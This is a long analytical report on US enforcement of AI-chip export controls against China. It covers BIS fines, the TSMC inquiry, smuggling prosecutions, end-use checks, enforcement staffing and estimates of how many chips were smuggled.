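But ZTE owed the $1 billion in the 2018 settlement to the Commerce Department alone. On a strict reading, that was also a stand-alone penalty, more than three times the size of Seagate's. BIS's ranking makes sense only if the 2018 settlement counts as a continuation of the joint one from 2017. There is a reasonable case for this, since the new agreement formally replaced the old one.

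BIS's press release on Applied Materials called the fine the "second-highest penalty ever imposed by BIS", while its annual report called it the second-largest stand-alone penalty. The annual report is right, because Seagate's and ZTE's penalties were both larger and only Seagate's was stand-alone. Supply Chain Dive repeated the press release's claim and named Seagate's fine as the highest. The headline of ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test* called the fine a record, although it was smaller than Seagate's. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* more safely calls it one of BIS's largest ever.

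A fine of $500 million would easily break the stand-alone record, but it would be less than a third of ZTE's total.

Excluding suspended amounts doesn't change the order of the five companies. BIS suspended half of Cadence's fine until the company paid its criminal fine, and about a tenth of Bosch's. Without the suspended amounts, Cadence's fine falls to $47.7 million and Bosch's to about $32.6 million.

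### No known fine for diverting AI chips

The best evidence on AI chips is BIS's list of the administrative orders it issued in fiscal 2025. Only ten of the 53 orders imposed a fine:

| Company | Goods and destination | Value of goods | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems | Chip-design tools to China | $45.3 million | $95.3 million |
| Alpha and Omega Semiconductor | Power-control chips and boards to Huawei | Not listed | $4.25 million |
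| Integra Technologies | Transistors and related parts to Russia | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| Andritz | Refiner plates to Russia | $3.2 million | $1.6 million |
| Haas Automation | Machine-tool parts to Russia and China | $29,254 | $1.5 million |
| Luminultra Technologies | Light-measuring instruments and test kits to Iran | $33,661 | $685,051 |
| GlobalFoundries | Silicon wafers to a Chinese company | $17.1 million | $500,000 |
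| Unicat Catalyst Technologies | Catalysts to Iran | $391,183 | $391,183 |
| Hallewell Ventures | A business jet to Russia | Not listed | $374,474 |
| Indium Corporation | Solder products to Russia | $96,506 | $180,000 |

The codes for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, 3A090 and 4A090, do not appear in any of these ten cases. In seven, all the goods were EAR99, the class for items that the rules cover but do not list as controlled. Exporters can send such goods to most customers without a licence, but these sales were illegal because of the country or company that received them.

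The two cases closest to AI chips involved semiconductors, but not processors for training or running AI models. GlobalFoundries, a US chip manufacturer, sent 5,697 wafers to a company on the Entity List. Alpha and Omega sent Huawei about 1,650 parts, including components that control electrical power.

None of the known settlements from the first half of 2026 was an AI-chip case either. Besides Applied Materials, Bosch and Exyte, three companies are known to have settled. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) describes a $1 million settlement with Teledyne FLIR, partly over thermal cameras. Solventum, a health-care company, and Coastal PVA Technology, which makes brushes for cleaning silicon wafers, each agreed to pay more than $1.5 million.

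The finding is strong for fiscal 2025, which has a full list, and fairly strong up to June 2026. It is weaker for the second half of 2026, when a smaller settlement could have attracted little attention.

### Why BIS may not have fined anyone

BIS agents helped lead the investigation behind the New York case over Super Micro's servers, and they detained some of the chips in the Houston case, so the lack of fines does not mean that the agency has ignored AI chips. The more likely explanation is who sells the chips and how.

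Seagate, Applied Materials and Bosch were large companies that sold openly to known customers, and the main dispute was whether the sales needed a licence. Each company had good reasons to settle because it could afford a fine and had a continuing business to protect. By contrast, most of the defendants in the chip cases allegedly hid the customer and worked through small companies, some of which did little other business.

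Real manufacturers, like front companies, may be unable to pay a fine. One such manufacturer, Coastal, sold SMIC companies $400,088 worth of brushes and related products, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026). BIS fined it $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods, but suspended the whole fine for a year because the company had shown it had limited ability to pay.

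Criminal cases may also take the place of civil fines. In fiscal 2025 BIS issued 29 orders against people already convicted of crimes, mostly smuggling guns and ammunition. All 29 took away their export privileges, usually for five to ten years from the date of conviction, and none added a fine. If BIS treats chip smugglers the same way, Hsu and Sun, who have pleaded guilty in the Houston and New York cases, are more likely to receive export bans than civil fines.

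A company can receive both a criminal penalty and a BIS fine, as Cadence did. But a criminal fine and forfeiture may leave Hao Global, the only corporate defendant in the chip cases, with little money to pay BIS.

The companies that made the chips and servers could afford large fines, but prosecutors have charged none of them. A civil case would not require proof of intent. But the first shipment, to Malaysia or Singapore, usually needed no licence before November 2026, so BIS would probably have to show that the manufacturer knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would send the goods on to China.

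There may also not have been enough time for AI-chip cases to lead to fines. Applied Materials made its last illegal shipments in July 2022, before the AI-chip controls existed, and BIS did not fine it until February 2026. If an AI-chip case took as long, a violation from 2024 would not lead to a fine until 2027 or 2028.

These explanations are hard to separate because they all predict the same result so far. The difference between open sales by large companies and hidden sales by small ones is probably the most important, since it also explains why prosecutors, rather than BIS's lawyers, have taken the lead.

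### The inquiry into TSMC

TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes chips for Nvidia and many other designers, is the company most likely to break this pattern, because it is large and the inquiry concerns parts for an AI accelerator.

In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found silicon made by TSMC. The silicon matched a design TSMC was producing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, and TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. TSMC later said in its annual report that it had told the US and Taiwanese governments in October 2024 that a restricted company might have obtained one of its chips. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that TSMC was also giving the authorities information and documents.

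In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more (BusinessWorld, *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*). Unnamed sources based the figure on the ceiling of twice the transaction value, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. It was therefore an estimate of the legal maximum, not a sum BIS had demanded.

The same article cites Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, who estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching the Sophgo design. A maximum fine of $1 billion implies sales of $500 million, or about $170 for each of those chips. BIS could settle for much less. If it fined TSMC 27 percent of the value of those sales, the same share it fined Seagate, the penalty would be about $136 million.

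TSMC's responsibility depends partly on what it knew. Its factories use US technology, so the foreign direct product rule required a licence to make these chips for Huawei. But the rule applies if the manufacturer has "knowledge" that Huawei is a party to the transaction, and TSMC's customer was Sophgo. Seagate and Bosch, by contrast, knew Huawei was the buyer.

The BIS inquiry into TSMC had no public outcome by late November 2026. Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, reported that it was unclear how or when the matter might end. Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* that BIS had taken no official action at that stage. The inquiry may still be open, because BIS normally keeps early settlement talks private until the company has agreed to pay.

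Under a new rule, chip manufacturers can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to decide how powerful a design is, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). The rule would make it harder for a future manufacturer to blame the customer, but it does not apply to chips that TSMC made years earlier.

If BIS fines TSMC, that would be its first known penalty over AI accelerators. TSMC made parts for a Chinese accelerator, whereas the defendants in the six criminal cases allegedly diverted finished chips or servers under U.S. export controls.

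### How one case dominates a year

BIS imposed $108,070,105 in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, and Cadence's fine was 88 percent of that. Nine other companies paid or owed the remaining $12.8 million, an average of $1.4 million each, with a median of $685,051. The other 43 orders that year carried no fine: 29 followed convictions, 13 were temporary export bans, mostly on Russian airlines, and one was a settlement.

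Most companies that BIS catches are not fined at all. It sent 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, about 45 for every fine.

BIS also reports that civil and criminal penalties together rose from about $16 million in calendar year 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The totals combine two kinds of money:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million | About 11 |
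| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million | 36 |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million | About 20 |

BIS describes the whole $324 million as penalties it imposed, but courts impose the criminal part. BIS also calls the change an "18-fold increase in the penalties collected", although the rounded totals give a ratio of about 20. If BIS measured how much the total grew instead of dividing one year by the other, the figure would be about 19, and rounding could explain the remaining difference. "Collected" is also wrong, because the civil total includes the half of Cadence's fine that BIS suspended.

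The Cadence and Walker cases make up most of the criminal penalties and, including Cadence's civil fine, account for $244 million, or three-quarters of the 2025 total. Without them, the total would be about $80 million, still five times the 2024 figure, but almost all of that growth is in criminal penalties. Civil penalties excluding Cadence's rose from $10 million in 2024 to about $13 million in 2025.

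Starting the comparison in 2024 also makes the rise in civil fines look larger. BIS fined Seagate $300 million in 2023, almost three times the total it imposed on all companies in 2025. Civil penalties therefore fell sharply from 2023 to 2024 and only partly recovered in 2025.

Most of the 2026 total also comes from one case. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said around the middle of the year that administrative penalties had already doubled from the year before, according to Torres Trade Law. The six known settlements up to June come to about $294 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. Applied Materials accounts for 86 percent of the 2026 amount. Without it, the six settlements' total would fall to about $42 million, and without Bosch as well, to less than $6 million.

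In September 2026, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described penalties as rising while government training and outreach slowed. Total penalties have risen, but the typical fine has changed much less. The median was about $1.1 million for the ten fines in fiscal 2025 and about $1.6 million for the six known settlements in 2026. With so few cases, even that increase could be due to chance.

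## How smuggling is found and how long a case takes

Investigators learn of chip smuggling from sellers, failed inspections, detained cargo, bank transfers and people inside the schemes. In the six US cases, the charges typically became public about two and a half years after the first alleged offence. Researchers estimate that smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China, and the US charges probably cover at most a quarter of them.

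### What starts an investigation

Export cases can begin with an end-use check, cargo detained at a port or a report from a whistleblower, according to Morrison Foerster. Prosecutors have described a clear starting point for only one of the chip cases, the one in Atlanta.

| Case | Earliest known lead | Did it start the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2025 | ALX Solutions failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore | Possibly |
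| Tampa | Law enforcement stopped two of the four exports | Unclear |
| Houston | BIS agents detained 32 circuit boards in Atlanta in February 2025 | Unclear |
| New York | BIS held up shipments to Company-1 before the charges | Unclear |
| Atlanta | Nvidia and Super Micro alerted law enforcement | Apparently yes |
| Los Angeles, 2026 | None made public | Unclear |

The two companies provided the tip, according to The Daily Signal's account of the Atlanta complaint. Nvidia told CRN that the complaint showed its "due diligence process works well". But five days before prosecutors announced that case, FDD, a Washington research institute, had called the New York charges evidence of "a clear failure of industry self-policing" in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026).

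Both can be right, because a company's checks are much weaker against people who know how they work. In the Atlanta case, outsiders allegedly tried to fool the sellers, while in the New York case, prosecutors say two of the manufacturer's own senior employees helped get false documents past its compliance team.

Sellers may also lose track of their products even when no insider helps the smugglers. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, points out that Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, or 18 percent of its revenue, while shipments there came to less than 2 percent. Nvidia says customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices. This is legal, but it means the billing address reveals little about where a chip is. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI-chip diversion, but on 3 December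 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening.

Bank and shipping records are most useful when investigators compare them, as they did with ALX Solutions. Banks see payments and customs officers see cargo, so neither can spot a mismatch without the other's records. Morrison Foerster advises banks to look for new companies that start moving large sums soon after a rule changes. ALX Solutions fits that description, because its owners formed it 20 days after the licence requirement began.

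Detaining cargo gives agents physical evidence and time to investigate. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports 705 detentions and 232 seizures of all kinds of goods in fiscal 2025.

Informants usually come forward later, once they face prison. Hsu, in Houston, and Sun, in New York, have agreed to cooperate. Companies can also help investigators. When prosecutors charged Lui in October 2026, an FBI official thanked partners in the "private sector", according to the Justice Department. That may mean a bank or a seller gave information.

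Journalists and researchers have found evidence in places that US agents do not control. Bloomberg reported that the Singapore company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have been in storage or at other sites. About a year later, prosecutors charged Shao with diverting servers while working on Megaspeed's behalf, as PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports, though the timing does not show that the reporting led to the charge. The research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to buyers that include universities. Such records can show that chips arrived, but prosecutors still need to prove who sent them.

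### How BIS chooses and carries out end-use checks

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 took place before the goods shipped, to test whether a proposed buyer was genuine. The other 1,786 took place after delivery.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes the process:

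1. A BIS specialist searches shipping and licensing records for risky exports and proposes a check.
2. The specialist tells the foreign government, the company or both that a visit is coming.
3. An official, usually an export control officer based at a US embassy, inspects the goods and collects documents.
4. The specialist recommends a rating, and a supervisor decides it.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist puts the company on a watch list and may open an investigative lead.

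Each check receives one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a breach, such as missing goods. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused access or had no office at its address.

The auditors found problems at several steps. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at exports from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Seven of the 38 checks that BIS rated unfavorable had not produced an investigative lead. BIS took up to 706 days after closing an unverified check to add the company to the watch list, and it left some companies off.

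BIS defended the programme by saying that nearly 20 percent of the checks aimed at Russia and Belarus had unfavorable outcomes. According to the auditors' figures, 38 of the 676 checks were unfavorable, which is less than 6 percent. The share reaches 19.5 percent only if it includes the 94 unverified checks.

A second audit covers exports to China and Hong Kong. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 post-shipment checks on about 9.3 million exports from fiscal 2020 to 2024, or one for every 14,600. BIS had left 99 of the checks open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. BIS managers did not know about the backlog until the auditors told them.

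The ratio of one in 14,600 understates coverage because, as BIS said in response to the Russia audit, most US exports are outside its authority or pose little risk to national security. The share of controlled, high-risk exports that officers inspect would be a better measure, but neither audit reports it.

More checks in China would also miss most of the alleged chip smuggling. The exporters in these cases usually declared a destination such as Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so their shipments would not appear among exports to China. Checks are most useful at the declared destination, where an empty warehouse could reveal the fraud.

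### Why a passed check is weak evidence

The New York case shows how smugglers might fill a warehouse with fake servers to deceive inspectors. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers that Company-1 was supposed to be keeping, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors say the team was looking at non-working replicas.

The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Sun and another broker relabelled and repacked them beforehand. The announcement does not state whether the replicas fooled the inspectors.

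Advance notice makes this kind of deception easier, because a few days can be enough to relabel boxes. Surprise inspections are hard to arrange abroad, since BIS may need the foreign government's consent to visit and the company has to let the officer in. Even an accurate inspection shows only where the servers were that day.

Replicas can make a passed check much weaker evidence that a company is honest. Suppose that one in five companies chosen for a check is smuggling, and that honest companies pass 95 percent of the time. If smugglers pass only 10 percent of the time, a company that passes has less than a 3 percent chance of being a smuggler. If replicas let smugglers pass 80 percent of the time, that chance is 17 percent, only slightly lower than the 20 percent before the visit.

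These percentages are invented, but the effect is general. Passing an inspection is good evidence against smuggling only if a smuggler would probably have failed it. Switching the servers on and reading the serial numbers stored in the chips would catch replicas that a count of boxes misses.

A failed check is usually more informative than a passed one, because an honest company seldom has trouble presenting its servers for inspection. But it does not prove a crime, since the company may have moved the servers legally or kept poor records.

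### Taiwan's case against nine people

Other governments can find smuggling that US agents miss and charge people US courts cannot reach. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over exports to China of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). They include an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro.

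Of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan to handle those eight. The authorities stopped another 56 servers, which are still in Taiwan.

Press reports disagree about the number of defendants. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026) both report eight. According to the EconoTimes article, prosecutors estimate the illegal profit on the 74 servers at more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 per server.

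The prosecutors say company staff must visit the customer for any sale of more than eight of these servers. The prosecutors call the Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. (Ruei-Tsang Chang, the fugitive in the New York case, worked for Super Micro.) If the allegation is true, the rule failed because someone responsible for applying it was part of the scheme. Super Micro says its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

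Taiwan's case moved quickly by US standards. Nvidia announced the B300 in March 2025, so at most 17 months passed between the first offence and the charges. The maximum sentence, which prosecutors want for four of the defendants, is five years, compared with 20 under ECRA.

In a separate case, Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers in February 2025, and its prosecutors later valued the transactions at $390 million. Neither case counts toward the US total, although the same manufacturers, brokers or chips may appear in American investigations later.

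### Staff and money

BIS had $87 million for export enforcement in fiscal 2025, according to its head of enforcement (Peters, 2026). That money covered every kind of controlled export, from gun parts to aircraft engines. He told Congress that "our resources are spread thin".

From fiscal 2013 to 2024, the enforcement side of BIS gained 76 positions, reaching 247, while the licensing side gained one, reaching 218. The 247 include analysts and managers as well as agents. These figures come from a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

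Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, says in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that most field offices have 10 to 12 agents. If all nine offices are about that size, they have roughly 90 to 110 agents in total. That total excludes BIS agents who work in FBI offices and investigators from the other agencies that handle export cases.

BIS had 25 export control officers overseas when it made its fiscal 2027 budget request, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025. With 25 officers, that would be about 65 checks each, or more than one a week, in addition to travel and reports. In a review of firearms exports, GAO warned that BIS risked inconsistent monitoring around the world because it lacked staff dedicated to end-use checks.

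BIS has asked for far more people in each of the last two budgets:

| | Recent level | Request for fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special agents | About 90 to 110 in field offices | Almost 200 more | 290 more |
| Overseas officers | 25 | 18 more | More than 40 more |

For 2026, the White House proposed raising BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million, or 64 percent, including a 123 percent increase for enforcement. Congress approved a 23 percent increase for the agency, according to Morrison Foerster, which is about $44 million of the $122 million requested. Several million dollars of that is for enforcing semiconductor controls.

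Even the larger sums are small compared with the trade BIS is trying to stop. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three deals that journalists uncovered. That is more than BIS spent on all export enforcement in fiscal 2025.

### From the first offence to the charge

Each delay in the table ends on the day the charges became public. Where prosecutors gave only a year, the table shows the range of possible delays.

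| Case | Alleged conduct | Charges made public | Months since first offence | Months since last offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2025 | October 2022 to July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 34 | About 1 or less |
| Tampa | September 2023 to November 2025 | 20 November 2025 | 26 | Less than 1 |
| Houston (Hsu) | October 2024 to May 2025 | 8 December 2025 | 14 | 7 |
| New York | 2024 to December 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 15 to 27 | 3 |
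| Atlanta | May 2023 to April 2024 | 25 March 2026 | 34 | 23 |
| Los Angeles, 2026 | 2023 to late 2024 | 1 October 2026 | 33 to 45 | 21 to 24 |

The median delay from the first offence is about 30 months, using the midpoint of each range. Dating the Houston case from November 2023, when the Hong Kong logistics company allegedly began smuggling, does not change the median.

The time between the last offence and the arrest or charges varies much more. In the first Los Angeles case and in Tampa, the alleged smuggling continued almost until the arrests, so the arrests may have ended it. In Atlanta and the second Los Angeles case, the conduct had stopped about two years before anyone was charged. Investigators in those two cases had to reconstruct old transactions from messages, invoices and bank records.

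Agents may not hear of a scheme until it has run for years, so the investigation can take less time than the delay from the first offence suggests. In Houston, ten months passed between the first known detention of goods and the announcement. The inspector general's office estimates, in a footnote to the Russia audit, that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. That estimate includes whatever happens after the charge, so it is not directly comparable with the table. Of the 290 cases BIS had opened on Russia and Belarus in the period the auditors examined, only seven had closed.

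The true delay is probably longer than 30 months. The controls began in October 2022, so the delay could be at most 34 months for a case that became public in August 2025 and at most 50 months for one that became public in December 2026. Slower cases over the same early smuggling may not be public yet, and leaving them out shortens the measured average.

### What the five-year limit allows

Federal prosecutors generally have five years from an offence to charge it. For a conspiracy, the five years usually run from its last act, so prosecutors can charge a long scheme more than five years after its first shipments. A court can also suspend the deadline for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from another country, which matters when the goods passed through Malaysia or Singapore.

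No deadline for charging AI-chip smuggling had passed by December 2026. The earliest possible offences, from October 2022, could be charged until October 2027. Smuggling from 2024 can be charged until 2029, and smuggling from 2025 until 2030, so any count of cases over those years is incomplete.

The three cases announced in 2026 all concern conduct from 2023 to 2025, so they are little help in estimating how much smuggling took place in 2026. A fall in smuggling this year might not reduce the number of new cases until 2028 or later.

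New agents will have a delayed effect because BIS has to recruit and train them before they can build cases, and existing cases suggest that an investigation takes between ten months and several years. If agents hired with the 2026 money start investigating in early 2027, most of their first charges will probably come in 2028 or later. More overseas officers could help sooner, since a failed check can give existing agents a lead straight away.

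### Estimates of how many chips reach China

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from simulating two smuggling routes many times, with the uncertain numbers drawn at random on each run. On one route, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. On the other, cloud-computing front companies buy large batches directly from server makers and send some of the chips on to China.

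The researchers took the number of companies and order sizes from known cases when possible. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock suggested a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers considered these figures unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and measures computing power. It estimates that smuggled chips had the power of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of physical chips is lower, at about 466,000, because a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one H100.

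Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways:

- **Diversion.** It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- **Resale.** It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each one might handle in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips in without using a dealer. This gave about 700,000.

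The figure of 660,000 comes from combining the two.

| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

The two estimates for 2024 are close, but that is only weak evidence that they are right. Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale method from CNAS, and both relied on many of the same news reports, so an error in those reports would affect both estimates.

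The largest uncertainty in the diversion method is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. No one has directly measured the rate for chips, and a rate of 10 percent would imply far more smuggling than a rate of 60 or 80 percent.

Trade statistics offer a more independent test. According to a September 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, since an exporter who hides the destination from Malaysian customs may still declare the goods on arrival in China, where importing them is legal. But customs services often record different values and countries of origin for innocent reasons, and the figures do not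 show which servers contained controlled chips.

### How much of it has led to charges

The share depends mostly on the New York case. Epoch AI converts all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. It attributes only about 3,500 to the other three cases that were public at the time and in which chips reached China. For instance, it attributes 1,776 chips to Hao Global, far fewer than the 7,000 or more that Hsu agreed to buy.

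Prosecutors charged Lui after Epoch AI published its estimate. At the price of the January 2024 order, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. If each server held eight chips about as powerful as an H100, that would add about 8,500 chips. The Atlanta case adds none because the defendants never obtained any chips.

| What counts from the New York case | H100-equivalents in all charged cases | Share of 660,000 | Share across Epoch AI's range |
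|---|---|---|---|
| All $2.5 billion of purchases | About 153,000 | 23% | 10% to 53% |
| Only the $510 million allegedly diverted in spring 2025 | About 41,000 | 6% | 3% to 14% |

The second row assumes that the servers diverted in those weeks had the same mix of chips as the rest. The table leaves out the 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites because prosecutors have not accused anyone of smuggling that number. It also does not add the more than 1,000 servers in the December indictment, because the $2.5 billion may already include some of them.

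US charges probably cover between 5 and 25 percent of the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. This range is partly circular because Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips from these same cases and an assumed detection rate of 25 percent. Dividing the chips in the cases by that total therefore tends to give a figure near 25 percent.

The Malaysian figures avoid this problem, but it is unclear how much of the gap in the trade data the charged cases explain. The charged cases with a known route through Malaysia add up to roughly $500 million, about a sixth of the gap. Some of that money was for orders that never arrived, which makes the true share smaller. But prosecutors have not named the country where Company-1 is based, and if it is Malaysia, the company's servers could account for much of the gap.

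The number of indictments is an even worse guide to the amount of smuggling. Prosecutors announced no AI-chip cases in 2024, though CNAS and Epoch AI both estimate that well over 100,000 chips were smuggled that year. One case can involve 400 chips, as in Tampa, or tens of thousands, as in New York. If prosecutors announce more cases next year, it may be because smuggling has grown, BIS has hired more agents, or a cooperating defendant has named former partners. Fewer cases could mean that the controls are working or that smugglers have become better at hiding.

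## Trade policy, new rules and pressure from Congress

Diplomacy with China has clearly affected which export rules take effect and when, but there is much less evidence that it has changed how often prosecutors charge smugglers or how heavily BIS fines companies. Charges and fines rose in 2025 and 2026, while BIS made fewer rules and President Trump opened the way for licensed chip sales to China.

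### Signs of a slowdown

The most obvious relaxation is the January 2026 rule that lets exporters apply to sell H200s in China. The rule sets a performance limit of 21,000. Going by Nvidia's published speeds, an H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the rule does not help a Chinese buyer who wants the newer B200.

Licensed sales could reduce H200 smuggling, because a company that can buy the chips legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. Smugglers may then concentrate on the B200 and its successors.

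The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed parties own at least half. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year that November, in response to trade negotiations with China. A year later, its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the pause to 10 January 2027.

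On the same day, 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension of several of its own trade measures by two months. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the two governments had held a trade call three days earlier. The matching extensions are strong evidence that negotiations determined when this rule would apply.

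The pause makes little difference to AI chips, because exporters already need a licence to send them to any company headquartered in China, whether or not it is on the Entity List. It matters more for ordinary goods, which often need a licence only when the buyer is on the list. During the pause, an exporter can usually sell these goods to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company without risking a fine, as long as the goods are not really for the parent.

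Additions to the Entity List stopped too. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS added 143 companies and other parties in 2025, the last of them in October, and none in the first half of 2026.

Lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) write in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that the agency also lost longtime senior officials, some of whom were encouraged to leave, and that new rules were fewer and simpler. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS communicated less with the public about export controls. If exporters get less guidance, more of them may break the rules by mistake, which could lead to more civil fines but not to more criminal convictions.

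Evidence that licensing slowed is weaker. Miller & Chevalier write that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed applications more slowly, but the bureau's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* gives an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 60 in 2024, which is a small increase for a year with a 43-day government shutdown. The average covers about 30,500 applications for all kinds of goods, so AI-chip licences could have taken much longer.

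### Why charges rose anyway

Enforcement continued without slowing while rule-making slowed. Prosecutors announced all six AI-chip cases in or after August 2025, BIS reported more indictments in 2025 than in 2024, and Applied Materials paid its $252.5 million fine in February 2026.

Early in the administration, in March 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic increase" in export penalties, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). He also said the United States would seek export-control commitments from other countries in trade deals.

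Some of the charges would probably have come under any president, because all six alleged schemes began before Trump took office in January 2025 and cases usually take years to build. Higher numbers therefore do not show that this administration is stricter than another would have been.

For the same reason, a decision to go easier on smugglers in 2026 might not reduce the number of new cases until 2028. Even then the decision would be hard to detect, because prosecutors seldom announce that they have decided against bringing charges. Officials in the National Security Division, which approves ECRA prosecutions, could also delay a case without the public knowing.

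### Whether charges follow the diplomatic calendar

If officials timed charges around diplomacy, they might announce unusually many or unusually few near concessions to China. Four dates are useful for testing this: the suspension of the Affiliates Rule (10 November 2025), Trump's H200 announcement (8 December 2025), the H200 rule (15 January 2026) and the extension of the suspension (9 November 2026).

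| New case | Announced | Nearest of the four dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 97 days before |
| Tampa | 20 November 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 10 days after |
| Houston | 8 December 2025 | 8 December 2025 | Same day |
| New York | 19 March 2026 | 15 January 2026 | 63 days after |
| Atlanta | 25 March 2026 | 15 January 2026 | 69 days after |
| Los Angeles, 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 39 days before |

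Two of the six announcements came within two weeks of one of these dates. About 23 percent of the days between 5 August 2025 and 8 December 2026 were that close. If each announcement were equally likely to fall on any day, two or more of the six would come that close about 43 percent of the time. The timing therefore shows no pattern, though only a very strong pattern would be visible with six cases.

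The Houston coincidence looks more striking, because the chance that at least one of six announcements would fall exactly on one of four dates is about 5 percent. But people would also have noticed a match with a summit, a tariff deal or a congressional hearing. If 20 dates could have counted as a match, the chance of at least one rises to about 22 percent.

Lui's case shows how easy it is to find a match afterwards. He was arrested more than a month from any of the four dates, but a grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, one day after CSIS had scheduled a webinar on the lessons of a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Adding the summit to the list would produce another apparent link.

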